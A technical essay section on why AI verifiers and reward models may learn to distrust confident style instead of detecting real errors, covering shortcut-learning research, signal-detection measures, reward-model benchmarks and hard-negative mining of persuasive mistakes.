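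Networks can rely on the easier feature even when the harder one is just as informative. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah, Tamuly and colleagues trained networks on images that each had a handwritten digit above a photograph. One class paired the digit zero with cars and the other paired the digit one with trucks, so either half of the image was enough to identify the class. When they shuffled the digits among the images after training, performance fell to chance. When they shuffled the photographs instead, performance hardly changed, so the networks had learned to use only the digits.

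In some of the team's synthetic datasets, networks relied on the simplest feature even though harder ones predicted the label better. Combining several networks didn't fix this, and neither did adversarial training, which here means training on slightly altered inputs. But Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers had demonstrated the extreme form of the bias on synthetic data because there was no general definition of a feature.

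*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it (its "availability"). In one experiment, a core feature predicted the label 90% of the time and a shortcut 85% of the time, but the shortcut's signal in the input was 64 times as strong. Networks relied on the shortcut more than an optimal classifier would. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and deeper networks showed more. The two-weight model above may therefore understate how strongly a real verifier would favour style.

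In the jacket problem, the style is probably easier to detect than the error. A phrase such as "I think" is enough to show hesitation, but finding the error requires recognizing that the second percentage applies to the price after the cut.

### When networks learn the harder feature

A network can learn a harder feature from the few examples where a shortcut fails, if training lasts long enough. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained small networks on strings of +1s and −1s with an easy feature and a harder one. The harder feature always gave the right label, and the easy one, the shortcut, usually did. The networks learned the harder feature more slowly when the shortcut was simpler or more reliable. But even when the shortcut was right 99% of the time, the network eventually learned the harder feature perfectly. It also kept the shortcut, in a largely separate group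 of neurons.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove a more pessimistic result for a similar case. The correct label depends on whether two features differ, so neither is informative alone, while a third feature nearly always matches the label. The network learns the third feature first. Once it classifies most examples correctly, the loss on them shrinks, which weakens the training signal for learning anything else. As inputs get longer and exceptions to the shortcut get rarer, accuracy approaches 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and zero on those that don't.

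The two results are compatible. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof covers training only up to about the point where the network would have learned the harder rule if there were no shortcut, whereas Qiu and colleagues let training continue past it. LaBonte and Muthukumar also ran simulations in which a larger share of exceptions allowed the network to learn the harder rule. In the enriched set above, the rule "assured means wrong" fails on the 16 assured right answers, so the verifier has exceptions to learn from. It would have far fewer if the developer took the right answers from a source that rarely sounds assured.

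These networks started from random weights, but most verifiers start as pretrained language models. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) studied early models of this kind that were trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, a second sentence that reused the words of the first usually did follow. Only 727 of the 393,000 examples were clear exceptions, in which every word of the second sentence appeared in the first but the second didn't follow.

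On a test made of exceptions to the shortcut, a model without pretraining scored 50%, which is chance, and the best pretrained model scored 77%. When the team removed such exceptions from the training data, most of the pretrained models fell to near chance too. Removing the same number of examples at random did not cause this drop. Pretraining had helped the models learn from a few exceptions, but they still needed those exceptions in the training data.

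Subtler exceptions needed more data. On a second task, judging whether two questions meant the same thing, the hard cases were pairs that used the same words in a different order. The training data contained 247 similar cases, and no pretrained model got more than 43% of the hard cases right. Even with direct training on thousands of hard cases, accuracy rose slowly, to around 90%. Persuasive errors may also need many examples, since they are selected for having subtle flaws.

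Ordinary accuracy levelled off after about three passes through the data, while accuracy on the exceptions kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stops training when ordinary accuracy levels off could therefore get a verifier that relies more on style than it would after more training.

More recent evidence is mixed. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on pairs of answers. In some pairs, only the right answer contained an irrelevant marker, such as a particular word. Raising the share of marked pairs from 10% to 90% barely changed the arithmetic accuracy of models trained on comparisons. But these models were generators, which can learn to include the marker and still do the arithmetic correctly. A verifier that rewards the marker will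 sometimes rank a wrong answer above a right one.

It is also unclear how much a larger model helps. The larger models in Tu and colleagues' study did better on the first task, but *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) found that misleading correlations harmed models' factual recall and made them less likely to admit ignorance, and that going from 100 million to 1 billion parameters didn't reduce the harm. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) still describes reliance on superficial cues as common in reward models trained on pairs.

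### Limits of the two-weight model

In the model, a and b are weights on two separate features that the verifier either can or can't read. Pretrained models already represent correctness to some degree. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) reports that a simple classifier, or probe, can predict whether a model's answer is right from its hidden states (the numbers the network computes internally). In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a number puzzle and found that disabling as few as three attention heads could stop it from checking its answers. The base model had similar components before this training. Enrichment might therefore mostly strengthen an existing signal, which would correspond to raising a.

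But this signal has limits. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe read a model's hidden states 48 tokens into its reasoning, before it had given an answer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.758 at predicting whether the answer would be right, while surface features of the text scored 0.515. Yet the probe did not beat every method that used only the visible text, so it may not have had access to much knowledge that the text lacked. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) cites earlier evidence that such signals are harder to read in mathematics than in trivia questions. Both studies also tested models reasoning about their own answers, while a verifier usually judges another model's. We also can't infer much about persuasive errors from an average signal.

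The model also simplifies by treating style and content as separate. *Text Style Transfer* (2020), a review of methods for rewriting text in a new style, called it an open question whether they are. Separating them remains difficult. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) found that numerical representations meant to capture only style still contained a lot of information about content, and that the boundary depends on how one defines the two. In the wrong jacket answer, the phrase "equal and opposite" both sounds assured and states the mistake. Similarly, adding "I think" makes an answer sound hesitant, but it also changes the content by indicating that the writer is unsure.

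Hesitation can be evidence of a flaw, so zero isn't always the best value for b. On the natural set, a verifier that misses some flaws would make fewer mistakes if it gave assured answers a little extra credit. For this reason, Hermann and colleagues measured bias against an optimal classifier, which itself makes some use of the shortcut. Enrichment causes trouble when it reverses the relationship between style and correctness, because the b that best fits the training data then has the wrong sign for the answers the verifier will later judge.

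## How can flaw detection be told apart from distrust of style?

A developer can't read the two weights of the simple model off a real verifier, so the developer has to use its scores to infer what it learned. Higher accuracy on persuasive errors doesn't show which of the four lessons in the jacket example it learned, because all four can produce that result. Most of the evidence that distinguishes them comes from the verifier's scores on right answers.

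### Sensitivity and criterion

Let H be the share of wrong answers that a verifier flags (hits) and F the share of right answers that it flags (false alarms). Signal detection theory, a standard tool in research on people who watch for faults, turns these rates into two measures:

- sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The theory assumes that suspicion scores for right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, and that the verifier flags everything above a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the curves. The criterion is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those centres, and a verifier with a lower criterion flags answers more readily.

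Suppose that enrichment has these effects on a verifier:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged (H) | 60% | 85% |
| Right answers flagged (F) | 20% | 45% |
| Sensitivity | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| Criterion | 0.29 | −0.46 |
| Accuracy, equal numbers of right and wrong answers | 70% | 70% |

Sensitivity has hardly changed, although a test that used only wrong answers would show a gain of 25 points. If only the threshold had changed, a verifier that flagged 85% of wrong answers would also have flagged 48% of right ones. The actual share of right answers flagged is only about 3 points lower, so nearly all of the change comes from flagging answers more readily, whether they are right or wrong. If F, the share of right answers flagged, had stayed at 20%, sensitivity would have risen to 1.88.

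The criterion would also have fallen in that case, to −0.10, because the midpoint shifts when wrong answers become easier to spot. A verifier can therefore have a lower criterion without rejecting more right answers, so developers should report F itself.

The assumption of equal widths may also fail. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested three language models on 168,000 factual judgements and recommends fitting curves of unequal width. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, changed sensitivity as well as the criterion. A developer whose verifier gives numerical scores can avoid choosing a threshold by calculating how often a randomly chosen right answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one.

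### Crossing correctness with style

A developer can't use sensitivity to tell distrust of style from general suspicion without splitting the rates by style. The table extends the invented case to the four kinds of jacket answer and shows the share of each that the verifier flags.

| Answers | Before | Flaw detection | Style distrust | General suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, assured | 60% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
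| Wrong, hesitant | 60% | 85% | 60% | 85% |
| Right, assured | 20% | 20% | 48% | 48% |
| Right, hesitant | 20% | 20% | 20% | 48% |

Only flaw detection raises sensitivity among assured answers. The hesitant answers then show whether the extra false alarms depend on style. If a developer compared assured wrong answers with hesitant right ones, a verifier that distrusts style would flag 85% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, the same rates as a verifier that detects flaws. The right answers in a test therefore need to be as persuasive as the wrong ones.

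Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran an experiment of this kind on five language models prompted to act as reviewers. In each of 19 tasks, an assistant recommended a restaurant that either met all of a customer's requirements or broke one of them. The models always saw customer reviews that included the evidence against the wrong restaurant. The team varied the assistant's account of how it had checked its choice, from no account to a step-by-step one in which it explicitly claimed to have rechecked the requirement at issue. The table shows averages across all five models for the version in which the customer reviews didn't name the restaurant they described.

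| Assistant's account | Wrong choices rejected | Right choices rejected | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 80% | 2.42 |
| Concise | 99% | 50% | 75% | 2.25 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.66 |
| Detailed, with claimed recheck | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.68 |

Reviewers rejected more correct choices when the assistant claimed to have been more diligent. Some of these rejections were reasonable, since in about 60% of their explanations, reviewers said they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Adding the restaurants' names removed that complaint, but reviewers still rejected more correct choices as the assistant's account of its work became more detailed. The rate rose from 5% to 30% for one model and from 25% to 65% for another, but barely changed for two Claude models.

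The reviewers caught almost every error, so the experiment provides little evidence about changes in sensitivity, and it doesn't cover errors that are hard to see. The detailed accounts were also longer and contained more claims to check. Chen and colleagues argue that length doesn't explain the effect, partly because false alarms stopped rising at the longest account. But in their example that account has eight steps and the one before it has seven, so the comparison hardly tests length. None of the reviewers had trained on persuasive errors, so a persuasive presentation can make a judge more suspicious without that training. A developer therefore needs to measure F before enrichment as well as after.

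### Changing only the wording or only the flaw

A rewording test changes an answer's style but keeps its content. If the score changes, the verifier is responding to style. An unchanged score doesn't show that the verifier can find flaws, because a verifier that gave every answer the same score would also pass. In the tests by Tiwari and colleagues, rewording barely changed the scores of two mathematical verifiers. Prompted judges are less stable. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested judges on twelve kinds of irrelevant changes, including changes to the order of the answers and their emotional tone. The median 2026 judge changed 9.7 of every 100 verdicts beyond what chance would produce, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o from 2024, so the problem persists in newer models. The number of changed verdicts doesn't show whether a judge favors or penalizes a style, so the developer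 also has to report the direction of the changes.

A minimal edit can introduce a flaw without changing the style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence that says Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes it wrong. One reward model scored the two versions almost equally, giving the right one 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66.

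When we edit one step of a longer solution, we also have to update the later steps that depend on it. If we change "25% of $60, which is $15" to "25% of $80, which is $20" in the correct, assured jacket answer, we also have to change the final price from $75 to $80. Otherwise, a verifier could catch the contradiction without noticing the real mistake. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, automate this for logical reasoning. They insert an error at a chosen step of a verified solution, recompute every later step from the faulty result, and check that the inserted step doesn't follow from the steps before it.

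The reverse edit repairs only the flaw in a persuasive wrong answer, which makes the answer right but leaves it just as persuasive. A verifier that has learned to detect flaws should score the repaired version higher. If both versions score low, the verifier is reacting to something they share. Checking only which version scores higher would miss this, because a penalty for style applies to both and cancels out.

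### Asking where the error is

A verifier can flag a wrong answer for a bad reason, so a stricter test requires it to locate the mistake. On ProcessBench, verifiers have to identify the first wrong step of a flawed solution and accept a sound one. The usual score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on flawed and sound solutions, which is low if either accuracy is low. On such a test, the score of the verifier in the invented case would fall from 69% to 67%, even if it located the mistake in every flawed solution it flagged, because its loss of accuracy on right answers outweighs its gain on wrong ones.

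Reporting accuracy on flawed and sound solutions separately is more informative than reporting the mean. The verifier trained in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) located errors more accurately than a prompted judge, by 15 points on one of the hardest sets of problems, and was also more accurate on sound solutions. A greater tendency to reject solutions can't explain both gains, because it would lower accuracy on sound ones. Small differences between prompted judges deserve less weight, since Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues found in *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) that changing a few words of the instructions could change the score by 3 or 4 points.

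A verifier can point to the right step without understanding the mistake, because the faulty step may also be the most confidently worded one, as "equal and opposite" is in the jacket answer. A critic's written explanation helps show whether it understood. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) scores judges by the reasons they give, because in its task a judge can easily flag a document for the wrong reason. Chen and colleagues made the same check and found that 98% of the correct rejections named the requirement that the restaurant had broken. Written reasons are weaker evidence of how a model reached its verdict, since it can reach a verdict in one way and justify it in another.

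### Looking for tells

Before training a verifier, a developer can test whether surface features such as length and punctuation predict the labels in its training data. The developer trains a small classifier on those features alone, so it gets neither the question nor any means of checking the answer. If the classifier is highly accurate, a verifier could learn to rely on the same features, although it may not.

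*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) applied this check to a benchmark of responses that either meet or ignore a particular user's requirements. Classifiers that saw only style reached at most 65% accuracy, and reward models' preferences held after paraphrasing. The paper concludes that the models don't rely on superficial cues, but if guessing gets 50%, 65% accuracy means style carries some signal that a verifier could use. Even low accuracy would not have ruled out such a signal, since a large language model can pick up patterns that a small classifier misses. Verifiers still need to be tested on mistakes by an unfamiliar writer.

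### Looking inside reward models

Interpretability methods examine a model's hidden states to find out what its score depends on. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) studied five reward models, four of them recent. For grade-school maths problems, they collected a concise right answer of about 170 words, a wrong answer of similar length, and a right answer that a language model had expanded to about 480 words. A reward model that judged only correctness would prefer the right answer to the wrong one equally often whether the right answer was concise or expanded.

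The oldest model favoured the verbose right answers. Several newer ones penalised them, sometimes ranking a concise wrong answer above a verbose right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect. The penalty resembles the style distrust that enrichment might cause, although the training data weren't persuasive errors. Expanding the answers may also have introduced mistakes into some of them, which would make part of the penalty fair.

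To test whether length itself was responsible, the team subtracted the average hidden state for concise right answers from the average for verbose ones, which gave a direction that represents verbosity. They then removed each hidden state's component along this direction before the model computed its score. This narrowed the gap between verbose and concise answers without reducing accuracy on the concise ones. Because the team intervened on the model, this is stronger evidence than a correlation between length and score, but the direction could also reflect other differences between the two sets of answers.

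The same five reward models all scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when "I'm not entirely sure" came before it, and adding that phrase to right answers lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. So a reward model can penalise verbosity and still reward a confident tone. Developers therefore need to test each feature of style separately, because opposite biases could cancel out in a single "style bias" score.

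Fein and colleagues also found that scores correlated with how closely a response resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. Some models may write better answers, so the correlations don't prove that authorship itself affects the score. Removing one direction wasn't enough to correct the effect. The team attributes this to the effect being entangled with content.

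*SteerRM* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states into many features that people can often interpret. It compares responses that differ in format, finds the features that respond to the difference, and suppresses them when the reward model scores an answer. Its effects on accuracy are easiest to understand with a benchmark that includes both correct and incorrect answers in each style.

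### RM-Bench and its successors

RM-Bench, which Liu, Yao and colleagues released in 2024, is such a benchmark. It has 1,327 prompts on chat, code, maths and safety. Each prompt has a right and a wrong response, both written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons. The Normal score averages results on the three pairs that match in style. The Easy score covers the pairs where the right response is more elaborate, and the Hard score covers those where the wrong response is more elaborate.

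In the two-weight model, Normal accuracy depends on a, the weight on flaws, while the gap between Easy and Hard depends largely on b, the weight on style. If Easy is higher, the reward model raises scores for elaborate style, and if Hard is higher, it lowers them. The table gives accuracies for several reward models, with the last two rows taken from *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) and the 2025 scores from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025).

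| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (2024) | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B (2025) | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M (2025) | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training (2026) | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted data (2026) | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |

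The first Skywork model had the highest average in 2024, yet it did worse than guessing when the wrong response was more elaborate. SOLAR had the opposite bias. By 2025, the best Skywork model had improved on matched pairs and nearly closed the gap between Easy and Hard, so it had become better at detecting flaws and less biased. The much smaller model from the same series still had a large gap.

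The two Gemma rows show how a higher Hard score can be mistaken for better flaw detection. Wang and colleagues estimated how each training pair affected the scores on RM-Bench, then reweighted the pairs to raise Hard accuracy at the expense of Easy accuracy and retrained the reward model. Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points, Easy fell by 14.0 and Normal fell by 1.5. The retrained model had a weaker preference for elaborate responses but was no better at finding flaws. *SteerRM* suppressed format features in another reward model and had a similar effect, with Hard up by 10.3 points, Easy down by 5.5 and Normal almost unchanged.

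A low Easy score can be a sign of distrust of style. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) studied reward models that combine separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. On Easy pairs, their penalty for length could outweigh the right response's advantage in content, giving the wrong response the higher score.

RM-Bench doesn't test whether a verifier distrusts confident writing, because its styles differ in length and formatting but not in confidence. It also reports only which response in a pair wins, so it can't detect a verifier that is suspicious of responses in general.

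On most of the 1,865 prompts in RewardBench 2, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), a reward model must pick the one right response out of four, so guessing gets 25%. The top model in the paper, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, scored 84.1%, and Fein and colleagues reported in 2026 that it still led the ranking. The Ties part of the benchmark has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It tests whether the model scores every right answer above every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. The right answers in Ties differ in content, but extending the test to right answers that differ only in style would help to expose style distrust.

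*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests process reward models on correct maths solutions that GPT-4o edited to introduce several kinds of flaw, including contradictions, missing conditions and false statements made with great confidence. The best model scored 68.8, compared with 83.8 for people. PRMBench also reports accuracy on right and wrong steps separately, so we can calculate sensitivity. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) still uses these accuracy measures.

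| Verifier | Wrong steps flagged | Right steps flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 21.2% | 4.5% | 0.90 |
| ReasonEval-34B | 48.4% | 20.9% | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2% | 17.1% | 1.16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 49.8% | 11.0% | 1.22 |

The larger ReasonEval model flagged more than twice as many wrong steps as the smaller one, but its sensitivity was slightly lower. GPT-4o also flagged more wrong steps than Gemini without being more sensitive. Models have improved greatly since these tests in early 2025, but the calculation works just as well for newer ones.

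Researchers still use several of these benchmarks. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, for example, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) evaluated a new reward model on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. Yet none of the benchmarks described here reports false alarms on persuasive right answers. PRMBench includes overconfident wrong steps but no matching right steps stated with the same confidence. Chen and colleagues did measure false alarms on right answers with persuasive accounts, but only for prompted judges. Fein and colleagues' verbose answers test length rather than persuasiveness in general.

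RM-Bench has some of the data needed for this measurement, because it includes each right response in three styles. If a verifier outputs a probability, the developer could set a fixed threshold and count the right responses it flags in each style. Scores from a reward model trained on pairs have no natural threshold, so the developer could instead compare the scores of the three right versions before and after enrichment. If the scores of the more elaborate versions fell relative to the concise one's, the model would have moved toward distrusting elaborate answers, regardless of any change in its accuracy on errors.

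## What happens when the most convincing mistakes are picked from ordinary model output?

A generator's ordinary output is the cheapest source of persuasive errors. A strong generator already writes some, and the developer only has to find them. The usual method is hard-negative mining. A hard negative is a wrong example that the current verifier scores highly, and one round of mining works like this:

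1. The generator writes many answers to each question.
2. The current verifier scores all of them.
3. An automatic check compares each final answer with an answer key, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring answers that fail.
4. People or a stronger model label the kept answers, for example by marking the first wrong step.
5. The developer adds these answers to the training data, retrains the verifier and repeats the process, because the new verifier will fall for different mistakes.

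Suppose a generator writes 1,000 answers to the jacket question. Of these, 900 give $75, 60 give $80 and 40 are nonsense. If the verifier scores the $80 answers at 0.9 and the nonsense at 0.1, the 50 highest-scoring wrong answers will all be $80 answers.

When the most convincing mistakes are picked from a model's ordinary output, a verifier can't learn to spot them by who wrote them if the right answers in its training data come from the same model. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) show what can happen when the sources differ. They trained a small scoring layer on top of a frozen vision-language model to judge image captions. When people had written all the right examples and a model had written all the wrong ones, the layer scored 36% on a general benchmark, which is worse than guessing. In best-of-n selection, it preferred captions that described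 things missing from the image.

The team then had an automatic checker sort the generator's own outputs into right and wrong ones, and trained the layer on those. The captions the layer selected named absent objects 5.1 points less often than the generator's default captions did. The same checker supplied the labels and the measurement, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of error. The new layer was the best at choosing captions, but it scored lower on a general benchmark than layers trained on artificially altered captions (61.5%, against 66.9% and 68.2%), so a developer who went by the benchmark would have rejected it.

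### PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues introduced hard-negative mining for process reward models in 2023, when they used it to collect most of PRM800K, their set of 800,000 step labels. After a small first phase, they ran ten rounds of the procedure above on solutions from a generator based on GPT-4, and people labelled the steps.

Some mistakes still fooled the finished model. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball into hers. The question asks for the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The flawed solution counts five ways to exchange balls of the same colour, out of 30 possible exchanges, and answers 1/6. But after Alice's move, Bob's bag has two balls of the colour she moved, so there are ten ways and the answer is 1/3. The solution is persuasive because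 its count looks complete, not because it sounds especially confident.

Only 13.2% of the solutions from the ten rounds reached the right answer. The team added some of these deliberately, and the automatic check misgraded others as wrong. Yet 74.1% of the labelled steps were right, because a wrong solution often starts with several right steps. A process reward model trained on PRM800K therefore trains on many right steps, often just before an error that the same model wrote in much the same tone.

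An outcome reward model doesn't have this advantage, because most of its labels would be "wrong". Lightman and colleagues considered PRM800K too skewed to use alone for training an outcome model. They trained theirs on 100 random solutions per problem instead, and combining the two datasets didn't improve it.

Step labels reduce the risk that a verifier becomes suspicious of correct steps too, but they don't remove it. A solution's score is the product of the probabilities the verifier assigns to its steps, so small drops compound. If mining lowered the probability for each correct step from 0.99 to 0.97, the score of a correct 15-step solution would fall from 0.86 to 0.63. Shorter solutions would lose less, so the ranking of solutions could also change.

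Researchers still build on PRM800K, for example to train critics by self-play, so its skew matters beyond the original experiment.

### The 80/20 test

Lightman and colleagues could not afford to collect a second large set of human labels without selecting for convincing mistakes, so they ran a smaller comparison with their large process reward model in place of human labellers. They trained a small selector model on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 solutions per problem. Of the solutions they kept, 80% were the most convincing wrong ones and 20% were the most convincing of the rest, whether right or wrong. The large model then labelled the steps, and the team trained new verifiers on those labels.

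The researchers measured how often each verifier chose a correct answer from 500 candidates, then compared the trend lines for mined and random data. Mining was about 2.6 times as data-efficient, so a verifier needed about 38% as many labelled solutions to reach the same accuracy. The largest mined set, which used 200 of the 1,000 available solutions per problem, fell slightly below its trend line. The researchers suspected that the selected solutions had begun to lack variety.

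The team also tried the last step of the recipe above, retraining the selector as labels came in. Training became unstable for reasons they couldn't diagnose, and the resulting verifiers were no better, so the controlled evidence supports a single round of mining. Repeated rounds may also help, and the team used them for PRM800K, but they had no comparison to test their effect.

The selector rated both parts of the 80/20 mix as convincing, so the style it rated highly was less likely to be a sign of a wrong answer than if the team had added random right answers. However, the 20% could also include wrong answers, so there may have been few right answers to balance the mistakes on problems that the generator rarely solved.

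Lightman and colleagues did not test whether their verifier distrusted polished style. Their results make severe distrust unlikely, because a verifier that strongly penalised polish would have passed over many polished correct answers among the 500 candidates. But the measure can't detect general suspicion, or a mild penalty on polish that is outweighed by better flaw detection.

Mining can change the style of the training data even when one generator writes everything. In *VeriGate* (2026), wrong answers that a process reward model scored highly were generally longer, in both words and steps, than wrong answers it scored low. If a developer mined such high-scoring answers and added randomly chosen right ones, length would help predict which answers were wrong. Lightman and colleagues' mining may have favoured shorter solutions, because multiplying step probabilities slightly penalises solutions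 with more steps. The direction of the difference depends on the verifier and on how it combines step scores, so the developer has to compare the styles of the selected right and wrong answers.

### Choosing uncertain answers instead

Mining for convincing mistakes requires an answer key, because without one the developer doesn't know which high-scoring answers are wrong. If a verifier's probabilities are accurate, a step it rates as 95% likely to be correct is wrong only one time in twenty, so labelling these steps mostly confirms what the verifier already predicts. A step rated at 50% is informative whichever label it gets, which is the argument for selecting answers the verifier is uncertain about.

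In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a verifier, in this case a process reward model, several output layers (heads) on one shared network. The heads start from different random weights, so they disagree more on unfamiliar steps. The method keeps a solution if, for some step, the heads' average probability is between 5% and 95% or their estimates have a standard deviation above 0.005. It ignores everything after the first step the verifier considers wrong. A stronger reasoning model labels the kept solutions, and the verifier trains only on those.

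On a pool of 100,000 solutions, this method matched training on the whole pool with half the labels, reaching an average score of 0.673 on ProcessBench. With the same number of labels, it beat random selection by 3.3%. The team chose its thresholds by trying several settings on this benchmark, which slightly inflates the best result, but most of the other settings also beat random selection. From about 1.06 million further solutions, the method kept 53%. A verifier trained on a random sample of those did better than one trained on an equally large random sample of the full set. A greater tendency to flag errors is unlikely to explain these gains by itself, because ProcessBench also includes correct solutions.

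Selecting answers by uncertainty gives a different training set from selecting them by persuasiveness. If every head scores "the changes cancel" at 0.98, uncertainty is low, so uncertainty-based selection skips the jacket error, which mining would select. But uncertainty-based selection also brings in right answers as well as wrong ones, so its training set should be more balanced. Duan and colleagues compared their method only with random selection and used a different measure from Lightman and colleagues, so we can't tell which method makes better use of labels.

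*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to pairs by requesting labels for those whose two answers are nearly tied. But such selection doesn't always help. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), which trained generators rather than verifiers, found random choice a strong competitor to a method that combined uncertainty with score gaps.

### Right answers among the hard negatives

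An automatic check sometimes marks a right answer wrong, for example because the answer is written as 0.5 and the reference answer is 1/2. Mining for convincing mistakes picks up a disproportionate share of these mislabeled answers, because right answers usually look convincing to the verifier and most wrong answers don't.

Suppose a generator writes 500 correct and 500 wrong answers, and the check misgrades 2% of the correct ones. The set marked "wrong" then has 510 answers, 10 of which (2%) are correct. Suppose 80% of correct answers look convincing to the verifier, compared with 10% of wrong ones. Mining the set for convincing answers selects 8 of the misgraded answers and 50 of the true mistakes, so 14% of the mined set is correct. The table keeps the misgrading rate at 2% and varies the other numbers.

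| Case | Right answers | Wrong answers | Right answers that look convincing | Wrong answers that look convincing | Share of mined set that is really right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 500 | 500 | 80% | 10% | 14% |
| Better verifier | 500 | 500 | 95% | 2% | 49% |
| Easy question | 950 | 50 | 80% | 10% | 75% |
| Hard question | 50 | 950 | 80% | 10% | 1% |

Right answers misgraded as mistakes make up a larger share of the mined set as the verifier improves, because fewer true mistakes still look convincing. The share is also highest on easy questions, which have many right answers to misgrade and few mistakes to find. Mining harder questions helps only if the check is equally reliable on them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a verifier without an answer key that rejected 0.6% of right answers on the easiest quarter of problems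 but 49.0% on the hardest. At the 49.0% rate, the mined set for the hard question would be 17% right answers.

Rule-based checkers for mathematics err mostly by rejecting right answers. One checker in the survey rejected 10.4% of right answers on a standard benchmark and accepted no wrong ones. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, rechecked 226,000 answers that a popular checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were right, and a hand check of 200 of these found one error. The most common causes of the wrong rejections were ordinary words in the answer, formatting and notation. If right answers in that set were also eight times as likely as wrong ones to look convincing, 83% of the "mistakes" selected by mining would be right answers.

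Programming has the opposite problem, since incomplete tests tend to accept wrong programs. A program that fails a sound test is usually a real mistake, but mining misses persuasive wrong programs that pass the tests.

The answer key can also be wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. At first, they marked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems besides the one it really failed. When they consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and the model's answer was right in every such case. As generators become better than the people who write answer keys, disagreement with the key becomes weaker evidence that a convincing answer is mistaken.

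### Lessons from search engines

Researchers who train search models met this problem earlier. They train a model to rank passages that answer a question above similar passages that don't. People usually label only a few relevant passages per question, so training treats the rest as irrelevant. *RocketQA* (2020) examined top-ranked unlabelled passages for 100 questions and found that about 70% answered the question or were highly relevant. *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* (Thakur, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to recheck MS MARCO, a large search dataset, and found such mislabelled passages for more than half of its training questions.

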